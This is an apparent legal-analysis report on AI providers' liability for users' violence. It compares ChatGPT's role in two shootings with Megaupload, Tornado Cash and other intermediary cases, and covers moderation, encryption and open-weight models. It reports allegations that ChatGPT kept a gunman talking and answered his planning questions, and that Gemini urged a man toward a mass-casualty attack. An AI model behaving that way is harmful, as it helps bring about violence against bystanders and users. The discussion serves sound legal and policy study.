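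British Columbia sued in September and argued that one phone call to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The suit also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian article, traces that allegation to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and dates the flag to June 2025, about eight months before the attack.

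This is far better evidence of knowledge than anything Florida has published about Ikner, because people had read at least some of the messages and discussed them. It is less clear how much they knew. Someone who describes scenes of gun violence may be writing a story, but almost certainly isn't if they name a school and a date. The messages themselves would show whether "discussed gun violence scenarios" or "was planning the attack" is the fairer description of what the reviewers saw.

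The evidence about purpose favours OpenAI. It banned the account rather than encouraging the user. Unlike Gross, who had a stake in his customers' distilling, OpenAI had no such stake in her plans, since a banned user pays nothing. If executives refused to call the police because they wanted to protect the company's image, as the plaintiffs claim, their motive was selfish, but it would also have made them dread a massacre.

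That leaves OpenAI's failure to warn. *Smith & Wesson* makes it hard to treat a failure to stop a crime as aiding and abetting, so the lawsuits fit negligence better. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with, and whether the decision not to call was reasonable given what the staff had read.

The date of the flag also matters for Florida. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT had no appropriate way to pass dangerous conversations to a human. Yet by June 2025, two months after the FSU shooting, an automated flag had led employees to discuss calling the police. Either OpenAI had such a system in April and it failed to flag Ikner, or the company introduced it soon afterwards. Florida has demanded the dates of OpenAI's policy changes, which could help settle this.

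### Reading the request

Megaupload could not tell from a film whether the uploader had a licence. A conversation can reveal more, because people tell a chatbot what they want and sometimes why. Since 2024 ChatGPT has also had a memory feature, on by default, that lets it refer back to earlier conversations, so it may have context for a question about crowds.

The difference from file hosting is partly one of degree, because Megaupload could search its files too. Ortmann did so when he used hashes to find the films listed in the search warrant. But a hash finds only copies of a file that somebody has already identified, while a language model can assess a sentence nobody has written before, and can do so for every user.

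A stored conversation makes it easier to prove knowledge when someone at the provider has looked at it, because it shows exactly what that person saw. That is stronger evidence than proof that a studio sent Megaupload a notice. If nobody looked at the conversation, it shows only what the provider could have found out, which may support a claim of negligence.

The log is very weak evidence of the provider's purpose. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI would hold a record of Ikner's plans whether it was indifferent to violence, was desperate to prevent it, or had never thought about it. The log may be excellent evidence of the user's intent, but a jury that has just read two hundred chilling messages may find it hard to separate that from the company's intent.

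### Writing the answer

ChatGPT composes a new reply, whereas a file host passes on what its users upload, and this difference removes a defence that has helped many other companies. The Supreme Court treated the social networks in *Taamneh* as passive, but it would be odd to call OpenAI passive when its software answered each of Ikner's questions.

Authorship therefore helps an accuser prove that the provider did something, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to do it. A model's replies come from training on enormous amounts of text and from general instructions, and its makers don't choose the individual sentences. Even the most extreme allegations don't establish intent. In another case that NPR describes, a family accuses Google's chatbot Gemini of pushing a man to "stage a mass casualty attack" near Miami's airport before his suicide. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline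 many times. If the family is right, the violent idea came from the product, but it is almost inconceivable that anyone at Google wanted Gemini to suggest it.

So plaintiffs look for intent in how OpenAI designed ChatGPT to talk. Joshi alleges that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, and that ChatGPT stayed in the conversation, accepted Ikner's framing and asked follow-up questions to keep him talking. Florida makes a similar point about the memory feature.

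Those features are almost no evidence that OpenAI wanted to help violent people. Follow-up questions and a good memory also help someone planning a holiday or revising for an exam, so competing companies would want both in their chatbots. The design may still be negligent if OpenAI knew that these features reinforced delusions and did too little about it. If an internal test showed that the model went along with violent plans and OpenAI then decided to release it unchanged, that would be evidence of recklessness.

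### Refusing one request at a time

An AI provider can also build a model that refuses particular requests. Roy and Lauria could only take a customer's messages or drop the customer, whereas ChatGPT can help a man with his essay and then decline to tell him when a building will be full. Refusing a request burdens the provider little, and an honest user who is refused loses one answer instead of an account.

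When a model fails to refuse a request, usually nobody has chosen that outcome, even though refusing is so easy that the failure can look deliberate. A model that answers a question it should have declined may have made a mistake about the context, just as it may get a date wrong. To prove intent, an accuser would need to show that someone decided on the outcome, for example by removing a refusal after learning what it prevented, as Virginia alleges xAI did with its safeguards.

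ChatGPT evidently had some safeguards when Ikner used it. Joshi acknowledges that it advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him a suicide hotline message, though she says he asked about suicide many more times. Its safeguards may have been better for users who might hurt themselves than for users who might hurt others. Like Megaupload's selective use of hashes, this difference mainly shows the company's priorities, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't have done anything about the risk to others.

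Joshi lists safeguards that she says OpenAI could have afforded, including filters on requests and answers, detection of users' intentions, and automatic escalation to a person. A plaintiff needs such a list to show that a safer design was feasible. The list would be evidence of intent only with proof of why OpenAI left a safeguard out.

### When only a machine has noticed

Providers look for dangerous conversations using classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories. A classifier might score a message 0.83 for planned violence and add it to a queue. Whether the company then knows about the plan depends on what happens to the message after that.

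If an employee reads the message, the company can hardly deny knowing what it says, since the law generally treats a company as knowing what its staff learn on the job. If nobody opens the queue, the company has a record it could have read, but no person has formed any belief about the user. Civil law sometimes calls this constructive knowledge, meaning what a careful company would have known, and it belongs with negligence. Treating it as actual knowledge in a criminal case would mean convicting people for something none of them was aware of.

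Joshi's claim goes further than knowledge from a flag. She alleges that Ikner's questions and ChatGPT's answers gave OpenAI "actual or constructive knowledge" of his dangerous use. Constructive knowledge is a reasonable claim to put to a jury. But finding actual knowledge on that basis would mean that a company knows whatever its software has processed. OpenAI would then know everything that hundreds of millions of people had ever typed into ChatGPT, and proof of knowledge would no longer distinguish it from any other provider.

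A provider should not be able to escape responsibility by making sure that nobody reads the flags. If reviewers sample a hundred flagged conversations and find that thirty contain serious threats, a manager who then closes the review team to avoid dealing with the rest is wilfully blind. If she closes it because ninety-nine of the hundred were song lyrics and crime novels, she has made an ordinary decision about money.

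If a provider's software automatically suspends accounts flagged above a certain score, the company can't easily dismiss those scores as meaningless in court. But a score that justifies suspending an account may not justify sending armed police to a teenager's house. So OpenAI was not being inconsistent when it reportedly banned Van Rootselaar in June 2025 without alerting the police, whether or not that decision was reasonable.

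### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words

Section 230, a US statute of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. It has protected websites from many lawsuits over their users' posts. If it covered ChatGPT's answers, many claims could fail before a court considered OpenAI's state of mind. The statute exempts federal criminal law but not state murder charges, so it could also affect Florida's criminal investigation.

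The protection does not cover information that the service itself helped to create. The statute defines the provider of information as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. Joshi expected OpenAI to claim immunity and argued in advance that it did not qualify, because ChatGPT reasons, analyses and actively communicates with its users rather than merely storing what other people have written.

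Joshi has the better reading of the statute, because the sentences that Ikner received did not exist until ChatGPT produced them. OpenAI could answer that a model only recombines what other people wrote in response to a user's request, and its statement that the facts were available all over the internet suggests this argument. But most newspaper articles also recombine what other people wrote or said, and the journalist is still their author. Immunity is more plausible when a chatbot searches the web and quotes a page word for word, as newer versions of ChatGPT can.

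The Constitution's protection of free speech is a separate defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a victim's widow's argument that OpenAI can't use it. The two defences are in some tension, because a company that claims an answer as its own speech will find it harder to say that somebody else provided the information. The company can avoid this problem by relying on its users' right to receive information. Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights, although she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

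Losing the immunity would only give a plaintiff the chance to prove intent, or to win on negligence without proving it.

### Watching everyone or not looking

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits depend heavily on the fact that OpenAI monitored users' conversations. A provider with no classifier and no reviewers would have had no flag, no worried employees and no decision for whistleblowers to describe. It would also have left Van Rootselaar's first account open. If courts impose harsher penalties on providers that review conversations than on those that don't, some providers may review fewer, and others may adopt designs that prevent them from reading conversations at all.

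The opposite danger is that providers watch everyone and report too much. Uthmeier wants questions like Ikner's to alert the police, who could then make "their own criminal threat assessment". A company that faces prosecution for a missed threat but no penalty for a false report would report many novelists, hunters and angry teenagers to the police. People who have violent thoughts and want help might stop mentioning them. OpenAI said in April that it tries to balance safety against "privacy and other civil liberties", and although it has an interest in saying so, the difficulty is real.

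These two dangers come from different legal rules. If liability depends on actual knowledge, a provider is safer when it knows less, so it has a reason not to look. Under a negligence rule, not looking may itself be unreasonable, which pushes providers towards more surveillance. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits the first problem, but only if the provider already suspected something.

One compromise is the US law on child abuse material, which requires providers to report what they find but gives them no general duty to search for it. That works tolerably well for images, because possessing them is illegal and a reviewer can usually recognise one. A threat in a conversation is much harder to judge, and a duty to report every possible threat would bring back most of the pressure to report too much. A better rule would require a report only when a trained reviewer has concluded that an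 attack is likely.

Providers also have options between doing nothing and calling the police. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm. This would help less with a planned attack, since few people who intend to kill others would nominate someone to stop them. But when a user threatens others, a provider could close the account, check whether the user has opened another, and have a second reviewer consider whether to call the police. Records of those steps would also be good evidence for the provider if a court later asked why it didn't call the police.

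## Services built so that the operator cannot see: Tornado Cash and private AI

OpenAI had stored the Florida State University gunman's conversations, so prosecutors could read what ChatGPT told him. Some providers design their services to keep no such record, or to keep one that none of their staff can read. Both hospitals and criminals want services like that. The provider may be protecting its customers' privacy or making sure that nobody can prove what it knew.

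The most developed case about such a design concerns Tornado Cash, software that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of its founders, Roman Storm, on one of three counts.

### When not knowing counts as knowing

The leading US decision on wilful blindness, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, arose from a patent dispute over a deep fryer. SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. A competitor, Sunbeam, commissioned a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha to develop one (Day Pitney, *The Supreme Court Retools the Test for Induced Patent Infringement*, 2011). Pentalpha copied SEB's fryer. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents that its product might infringe, but didn't tell him about the copying (Arner, *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, 2011).

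In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court treated Pentalpha as if it had known about the patent because it had been wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which the Supreme Court rejected as too weak.

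The first requirement protects most private services because the operator's belief must concern a fact that matters to the charge, as Pentalpha's did. The operator of a popular encrypted chat service can be almost certain that some user is planning a crime, but so can every telephone company, and such a general belief does not make either of them wilfully blind.

The second requirement depends on why the defendant avoided the fact. The justices could think of no motive for withholding the information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. An operator has an obvious other motive for using encryption, so that choice is much weaker evidence.

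Wilful blindness is also only a substitute for knowledge, so proving it is not enough for an accuser who has to show purpose.

### How Tornado Cash works

Ethereum, the network on which people trade the currency ether, records every payment on a public ledger. An employee paid in ether gives her employer her wallet address, and the employer can then see what the wallet holds and whom she pays from it.

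Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev built Tornado Cash to break this trail. *Tornado Hit by the Department of Justice* (Weaver, 2023) explains that a user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, into a pool, waits, and withdraws the same amount later. If 500 people have each deposited one ether, a user who withdraws to a new address supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that he made one of the 500 deposits without revealing which. Since all the deposits are the same size, the amount doesn't identify him either. A third party called a relayer can make the withdrawal for him for a fee, so he doesn't have to send money from an old address to pay the network's charges.

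The pools are programs on Ethereum that nobody can alter, including the founders. But the founders ran a website that gave ordinary users easy access to the pools. They also created a token called TORN, which relayers had to buy, and hoped to profit from it.

Anyone could see on the ledger which addresses had paid into a pool, so after a large theft Tornado Cash's founders could watch the stolen money arrive. But they could not see which withdrawals belonged to the thief, or who the thief was.

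### What prosecutors relied on

US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. According to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023), the service laundered more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, and the founders chose not to check customers' identities and kept operating after hacking victims asked them for help. An FBI official said the two men "turned a blind eye". In law, that phrase describes people who arrange to stay ignorant, but the indictment accuses the founders of knowing about the laundering.

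Much of the evidence concerns a theft of more than $600 million in March 2022 from a network used by the game Axie Infinity. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. Storm told his co-founders they urgently needed to tell everyone that they kept such people out, according to DL News' *Tornado Cash founders agonised over KYC almost a year before sanctions, prosecutors*. The founders then made the website reject addresses on the US sanctions list.

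A hacker could get around the block by first moving the money to a new address. At trial, investigator Philip Werlau pointed out that the founders had also left the block off their command-line tool, another way of reaching the pools. He compared this to closing only one of a building's two doors, according to Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case*. But a skilled hacker could send money to the pools directly, so adding the block to the tool would have achieved little. Weaver also noted that the screening reportedly came from Chainalysis, a compliance specialist, and asked why Chainalysis wouldn't be liable too if the block was so poor.

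The stronger allegation is that the founders agreed in private chats that the block wouldn't work, then cited it when they announced that they complied with sanctions. If that is true, the false assurance would be worse than the weak safeguard, as with Megaupload's Abuse Tool. Weaver thought the charges were generally sound but had some doubts about the sanctions count, because the founders had at least tried to keep North Korea out.

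The messages about identity checks are more ambiguous. In November 2021 Semenov asked whether the others wanted to add such checks, and Storm replied that he was "speechless". A committed privacy activist would have been as appalled as a money launderer, because a register of users' names could expose the people the software was meant to protect.

Some months later Storm proposed a separate version with identity checks. In May 2022 an investment firm that had put $900,000 into the project answered that the "market need seems quite thin". Weaver goes too far in concluding that the founders knew a non-criminal version would not be a viable business, since honest people may also refuse to send their passports to a small software company. Storm's proposal shows that he was willing to consider a less private product, which is mild evidence against the theory that he wanted criminals as customers.

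Werlau testified that the founders could have kept a register of users outside the blockchain. On cross-examination he agreed that nothing like it existed for Ethereum, so the lack of a register is weak evidence about these founders in particular.

Prosecutors also made a serious mistake with the internal communications. The indictment attributed to Pertsev a message asking how one goes about "cashing out 600 mil". White reports in *The Tornado Cash case* that Pertsev had only forwarded the message, which was written by a journalist researching a story about the theft. The mistake made a reporter's innocent question look like damning evidence against a founder.

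### The verdict, count by count

The trial lasted four weeks. The jury's verdict form, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025), lists three counts:

- **Count One, conspiracy to commit money laundering:** no verdict.
- **Count Two, conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business:** guilty.
- **Count Three, conspiracy to violate US sanctions:** no verdict.

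Counts One and Three each carry up to 20 years in prison, and Count Two carries up to five.

The name of Count Two is misleading because the jurors did not have to decide whether Storm needed a licence. Prosecutors had originally alleged both that he failed to register the business and that he knowingly transmitted criminal money. They dropped the first allegation in May 2025, after the Justice Department told its lawyers to stop charging that kind of regulatory violation in cryptocurrency cases. Under the remaining theory, he was guilty if he had agreed to run a business that moved money he knew to be criminal. Venable (2025), a law firm, nevertheless described the conviction as a precedent that services like Tornado Cash cannot operate without the required licences.

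That is mainly a question of knowledge, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal* emphasises that Storm knew the proceeds of numerous thefts went through the service. The result is consistent with jurors agreeing about what Storm knew but disagreeing about whether he had joined the criminals' schemes. But a deadlocked jury gives no reasons, and the jurors may have disagreed about something else, such as the tracing of the sanctioned funds.

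### The argument over acquittal and retrial

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him on all counts. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two unresolved ones.

His lawyers then cited *Cox* to Failla. Prosecutors answered that Cox had an effective system for dealing with infringement, whereas Storm's response to crime was "window dressing at best", according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). They said he had told victims he had little control over the software, although he and his colleagues had made more than 250 changes to its infrastructure. Both statements could be true, because the founders could change the website but not the pools that held the money. *Cox* is unlikely to help Storm much on Count Two, because that count's statute covers knowingly moving criminal funds.

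At a hearing in April, Failla pressed prosecutor Ben Arad to say when running the service had become a crime. Arad answered that every step Storm took to further the service was criminal, according to *Acquittal For Storm?*, an article by L33tz on The Rage, a news site sympathetic to Storm. The judge objected that Microsoft improves Windows for everyone, including criminals, and said an improvement that helps good and bad users equally can't be enough.

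Arad's best example was a new system for relayers that the founders introduced in March 2022. He argued that it made users more anonymous and increased demand for TORN, and that Storm could have made the service "less hospitable" to criminals but wanted their money too (Baydakova, in *No Acquittal For Storm Today*). Failla doubted there was evidence that the founders had designed the improvements to help criminals. Better anonymity also helps an employee hide her salary, so the upgrade is weak evidence of whom the founders meant to help. Storm's lawyer Keri Axel compared him to the sugar sellers in *Falcone*, who had no stake in their customers' stills. The comparison is weaker if TORN's price rose with criminal use, and prosecutors say the founders cashed out more than $12 million.

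Another of Storm's lawyers, Brian Klein, said that criminal money made up at most 15 percent of what the service handled over the whole period. If the $1 billion that prosecutors cite is 15 percent, the total was nearly $7 billion. But according to The Rage, an FBI agent testified that almost half of the money the service handled between 22 April and 19 May 2022 came from the Axie Infinity theft. Both figures can be correct, since Storm may have been running a mostly lawful service that North Korea used heavily for those four weeks. The second figure is more relevant to what he knew that spring.

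Failla ended the hearing without a decision. The possible dates for a retrial ran from late October 2026 to January 2027.

Courts have punished the operators of other mixers, as services like Tornado Cash are called, but those cases have done little to settle what a mixer's design shows about its operator's intent. The founders of Samourai Wallet pleaded guilty and were sentenced to five and four years. An appeals court upheld the conviction of Bitcoin Fog's operator in September 2026, but according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the ruling dealt with where prosecutors could bring the case and whether they had linked him to the service.

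A Dutch court was less hesitant about Tornado Cash itself and convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024, as Moneyness' *I didn't launder the cash, your honor. The robot did* (2024) reports. It sentenced him to more than five years, and he has appealed. The court said he "chose to look away from the abuse" (quoted on Slashdot). Dutch law generally treats knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result as a form of intent, so a design without controls can be stronger evidence of intent there than in an American court that requires purpose.

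### The privacy advocates' answer

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, used Tornado Cash for its own political activity. Its piece *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* describes two other lawful users, one who wanted to keep his pay private and one who raised money for the defence of Ukraine. These are good reasons to want such a tool on a network where every payment is public, whereas hardly any customers of a nudification site have good reasons to use it.

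Advocates also object to treating privacy itself as suspicious. Prosecutors told the jury that when the defence said privacy, "what that really means is hiding money for criminals", according to L33tz's *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*. That claim assumes what the prosecutors had to prove. If hiding payments were evidence of criminal intent, closing curtains and sealing envelopes would be too.

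Their legal arguments have been less successful so far. Coin Center argues that publishing software is speech, and that people who never control users' money should not count as transmitting it. Failla rejected both arguments before the trial. Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder* reports that she said she could not simply accept that Storm was "being prosecuted merely for writing code". He had also helped run a website and a business. An author who only publishes a program has a stronger defence than one who keeps operating it.

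The advocates' best point is about timing. Klein said the government had never argued that Tornado Cash was criminal at its inception. The founders decided to hide the link between deposits and withdrawals before North Korea had used the service, so that decision is poor evidence of what they wanted in 2022. Their conduct after they learned about the thefts is much better evidence.

### AI contracts without logs

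AI providers sell privacy too. By 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for businesses that built on its models let it keep their requests and the models' answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A business could apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI did not store the requests or answers after responding. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offered similar agreements.

Hospitals want these contracts because they have to protect patients' records, and law firms want them because they owe clients confidentiality. Both also have reason to worry that their data could be kept as evidence for other people's lawsuits. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because the New York Times wanted them as evidence in its copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, since it had nothing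 of theirs to preserve.

A provider can examine a conversation without keeping it. The model has to read the request, so the provider can run a classifier on it at the same time and keep only the result. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it retain the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers. OpenAI scanned uploaded images for child abuse material and could keep any it suspected for human review.

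The provider also knows who is paying, how many requests each customer makes, and what outsiders complain about. If a small dental practice sends two million requests in a night, the provider can ask why without reading them. OpenAI required customers to get its approval for zero retention, so it could check who they were instead of storing what they wrote. A provider that offered zero retention to anonymous buyers would find that decision harder to explain.

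### Encrypted chat

End-to-end encryption normally means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. In a conversation with an AI model, the recipient is a program on the provider's server, which has to read the message to answer it. So providers that promise encrypted chat have to explain what happens on that server.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a user's phone. Apple says the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and then delete it, and that even staff with administrative access cannot see it. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check these claims. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025. Proton says it keeps no logs and encrypts saved conversations so that only the user can open them. Its servers still handle the readable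 text while the model is answering, so users have to trust Proton not to record it then.

Private AI services appeal to people with an illness they haven't told anyone about, journalists protecting a source, and companies with trade secrets. Their providers can still see that an account exists, whether it is paid for, and roughly when and how much it is used. They also receive complaints. If a woman emails the provider to report that a stalker is using the chatbot to write threats to her, and forwards the threats, the provider can read her email despite the encryption on the server.

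Encryption does not stop a model from refusing requests. A model can decline to explain how to make a bomb without any employee learning that somebody asked, so a provider that says it had to remove refusals to protect privacy is giving a poor reason. Encryption does stop the provider from noticing a pattern across many conversations, or having a person judge a difficult one, as OpenAI's reviewers did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

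### Models on the user's own machine

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. Someone who runs the model on their own computer sends the developer nothing. A hospital can use such a model without patients' records leaving the building, and a law firm can use one on a machine with no internet connection.

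The developer of an open model can count downloads from its own page, read public reports of misuse, and look at modified versions that people publish. It usually receives no payment, and it cannot see how much anyone uses the model, ban a user, or withdraw a copy. Tornado Cash's founders were in a similar position because they could not change its pools, but they still ran the website through which many people reached those pools. A developer that also hosts its open model has a similar responsibility for the hosted version, where it can still act.

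The developer's chance to prevent misuse therefore comes mostly before release. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of their training data. It had also retrained the larger model for harmful tasks to see how capable an attacker could make it. Records of such tests are good evidence of a developer's attitude, especially if they show what result would have stopped the release.

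Publishing a model's weights is weak evidence that the developer wants to avoid knowing how people use it. A developer may publish weights to attract researchers, to compete with a more expensive rival, or because it believes that powerful tools should be widely available. In each case the developer becomes less able to see what users do, but that need not be its aim.

### Privacy by design or avoidance

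The best evidence is usually the reason people recorded when they made the choice. A request from a hospital or a review of data protection law supports an innocent explanation. A memo that recommends storing less because stored data attracts lawsuits is ambiguous, since careful companies also worry about lawsuits and theft. A memo saying that fraud reports keep arriving and logging should stop before anyone can prove the company read them would come close to meeting both parts of the *Global-Tech* test.

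If nobody recorded why a provider gave up its logs, the safeguards it kept help show its motive. A provider that only wants to keep conversations private has no reason to ignore complaints, accept payments from people it has banned, or remove the model's refusals, because honest customers lose no privacy when these safeguards stay in place. A provider that gives up all of them along with its logs has done much more than privacy required.

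Timing matters because a person can't deliberately avoid a fact before suspecting it. A service encrypted from its first day, like Tornado Cash's pools, is hard to describe as a reaction to its users' crimes, but that description is much easier to support when a service stops keeping records a week after its abuse team reports a fraud ring.

But a change can follow more than one warning. In November 2025 OpenAI said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that no one but the user, not even OpenAI, could read them. It was then resisting a demand from the New York Times for 20 million users' conversations and facing lawsuits over users' suicides. The timing is equally consistent with wanting to protect users from the newspaper's lawyers and with wanting to hold less evidence for the next lawsuit. OpenAI said that automated systems would still look for safety problems and that a small team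 of reviewers might see the most serious cases. If it keeps that promise, the first explanation becomes considerably more likely.

The scope of a change can also show why a provider made it. A provider that stops logging for all its customers, or for every hospital, may well be selling privacy. But if it stops logging only for accounts its abuse team has flagged, it is avoiding confirmation of what it already suspects, as Pentalpha did when it had its lawyer look for patents without telling him which fryer it had copied.

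## Comparing the cases and testing the inference on usage data

The disputes so far involve the same few kinds of evidence, so we can compare them in a table. Where no court has tested the facts, as with Megaupload and the AI companies, the entries give the accusers' version or mark a point as disputed.

| Case | Lawful use | Income from misuse | Encouragement | Response to notice | Concealment | Visibility of content | Outcome |
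|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar sellers (*Falcone*) | Large | High for some | None shown | No notice shown | None shown | Knew where the sugar went | Convictions reversed |
| Direct Sales | Small at those quantities | Unknown | Bulk lots and discounts | Kept most of the practice | None shown | Saw every order | Convicted |
| Lauria | Most customers | Small | None shown | No notice shown | None shown | Took messages | Indictment set aside |
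| Betamax | Large | Unknown | None found | Not an issue | None shown | None | Sony won |
| StreamCast | Small but real | High, from advertising | Courted Napster's users | Refused help with monitoring | Blocked suspected monitors | None | Liable |
| Megaupload | Disputed | Unknown | Paid known infringers | Selective removal | Edited list, misleading removals | Could open files | Three guilty pleas, no US trial |
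| Gun makers | Large | Unknown | Weak allegations | Kept supplying dealers | None shown | Did not see dealers' sales | Makers won |
| Cox | Very large | Flat fee | None shown | Warned many, disconnected few | None shown | Saw notices only | Cox won |
| Nudification sites | Almost none | Nearly all | Offered to undress anyone | Unclear | None shown | Generated it | Settlements and closures |
| Rytr | Disputed | Unknown | None alleged | No notice alleged | None shown | Generated it | Order withdrawn |
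| Grok image editing | Substantial | Unknown | Musk's post, ambiguous | Block on X after two weeks | Allegedly false assurances | Generated and posted it | Undecided |
| ChatGPT and two shootings | Very large | Negligible | None shown | Banned one killer, did not call police | None shown | Generated and stored it | Undecided |
| Tornado Cash | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Weak block | Allegedly false assurance | Public ledger, no names | Storm guilty on one count of three |

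A court or jury ruled for or against the supplier in eight of these disputes, and the factor that best matches the results is whether the supplier encouraged unlawful use. Direct Sales and StreamCast sought unlawful customers and lost. The sugar sellers, Lauria, Sony, the gun makers and Cox either did not seek them or could not be shown to have done so, and they won. Storm fits less well, because the jury convicted him on a count that depended mainly on what he knew.

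The extent of a product's lawful use tracks the outcomes of these cases only at the extremes. Morphine has excellent lawful uses, but Direct Sales lost because of the quantities it sold. A company's response to notice of unlawful use is also a poor guide to the outcome, since Cox disconnected almost nobody for infringement and won.

Income from misuse doesn't match the outcomes of these cases either, at least where the accuser has to prove intent. It matters more under vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that makes a company answer for infringement it profited from directly and could have stopped, even if it didn't know about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the jury had also found Cox vicariously liable, but an appeals court reversed that finding because subscribers paid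 the same monthly fee whatever they did online. An AI provider that charges for each picture might therefore be more exposed than one that sells a flat subscription, although neither way of charging is strong evidence of the provider's intent.

Concealment may be a weaker predictor of liability than it looks. StreamCast lost and three of Megaupload's staff pleaded guilty, but investigators had read both companies' messages. Nobody searched ten years of the sugar sellers' correspondence, so some of the sellers left blank in the concealment column may have concealed things too.

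Whether a provider could see its users' content has not predicted much about who won. StreamCast lost even though it could not see what its users copied, while Lauria, whose staff took his customers' messages, won. The cases in which the provider generated the content itself have so far led to settlements and a withdrawn order, and others are pending, so we don't yet know how courts will treat such providers.

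The match between encouragement and outcome is also partly a result of the legal test. *Grokster* and *Cox* made encouragement one of the few ways to prove intent, so companies that encouraged infringement lose. A founder who privately hoped for piracy but was careful never to encourage it would appear in the table as an innocent defendant who won.

### Megaupload's features in an AI product

Several of Megaupload's features have close counterparts in AI products. The table includes custom bots, chatbots that users set up with their own instructions and publish for others.

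| Megaupload | AI counterpart | Innocent reason | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for popular files | Payments to the makers of popular custom bots | Good makers go where they can earn money | Staff notes on what the paid bots did |
| Disabling one link and leaving the others | Closing flagged free accounts but keeping flagged accounts that pay | Paying customers are easier to identify, and many flags are wrong | How staff treated free and paying accounts after confirming the same abuse |
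| 72-minute limit for free viewers | A free allowance that runs out during long jobs | Computing costs money | What users were doing when they decided to pay |
| Infringing files left out of the Top 100 | Abusive bots left out of the public ranking but still available by link | The provider doesn't want to promote borderline bots | Who hid each bot, and why they left it running |
| Hash matching for child abuse material only | A strong filter for one harm and a weak filter for another | Some harms are easier to recognise | Test results for any filter the provider rejected |
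| Deleting idle files | Deleting conversations after a few days | Privacy and the cost of storage | When the provider chose the period, and why |

Suppose a bot imitating an angry bank customer earns its maker $3,000 under a formula that pays by the message. The payment would be the same whether call centres were using the bot to train staff or fraudsters were rehearsing on it. If an employee had described the fraud in a note and approved the payment anyway, the provider would be in much the same position as Megaupload after van der Kolk's lists.

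Selective removal is weaker evidence. Complete Music Update observed that US courts had generally accepted removal systems as poor as Megaupload's, and that prosecutors hoped to distinguish the site partly by its rewards.

The same caution applies to an AI provider that closes 80 of every 100 flagged free accounts but only 20 of every 100 flagged paying ones. Flags on free accounts may be right more often, because spammers can open those accounts by the thousand, so the gap alone doesn't prove greed. A fairer comparison would include only accounts where a reviewer had confirmed the same kind of abuse. If the gap persisted there, it would be hard to explain by anything other than money.

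### What providers measure and publish

AI providers could answer many of these questions with tools they have. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any whose description still contains private information.

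In a sample of one million conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that more than 10 percent were about developing web and mobile applications. They also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to produce search engine spam, and Anthropic banned the network. This kind of abuse is hard to see in a single conversation, because one spam article can look like any other article. Anthropic has since combined Clio with classifiers to investigate and ban other accounts, including one behind a business that ran influence campaigns for several clients.

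Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate a million would cost about $490, so cost is a weak excuse for a large provider not to know roughly what people were doing with its model.

But Clio is better at measuring what is common than what is rare. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94 percent in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. That accuracy is good for a survey of topics, but if one conversation in a thousand is misuse, the 6 percent error rate is sixty times the rate an accuser wants to measure. Real abusers also disguise their requests, which the artificial users had no reason to do.

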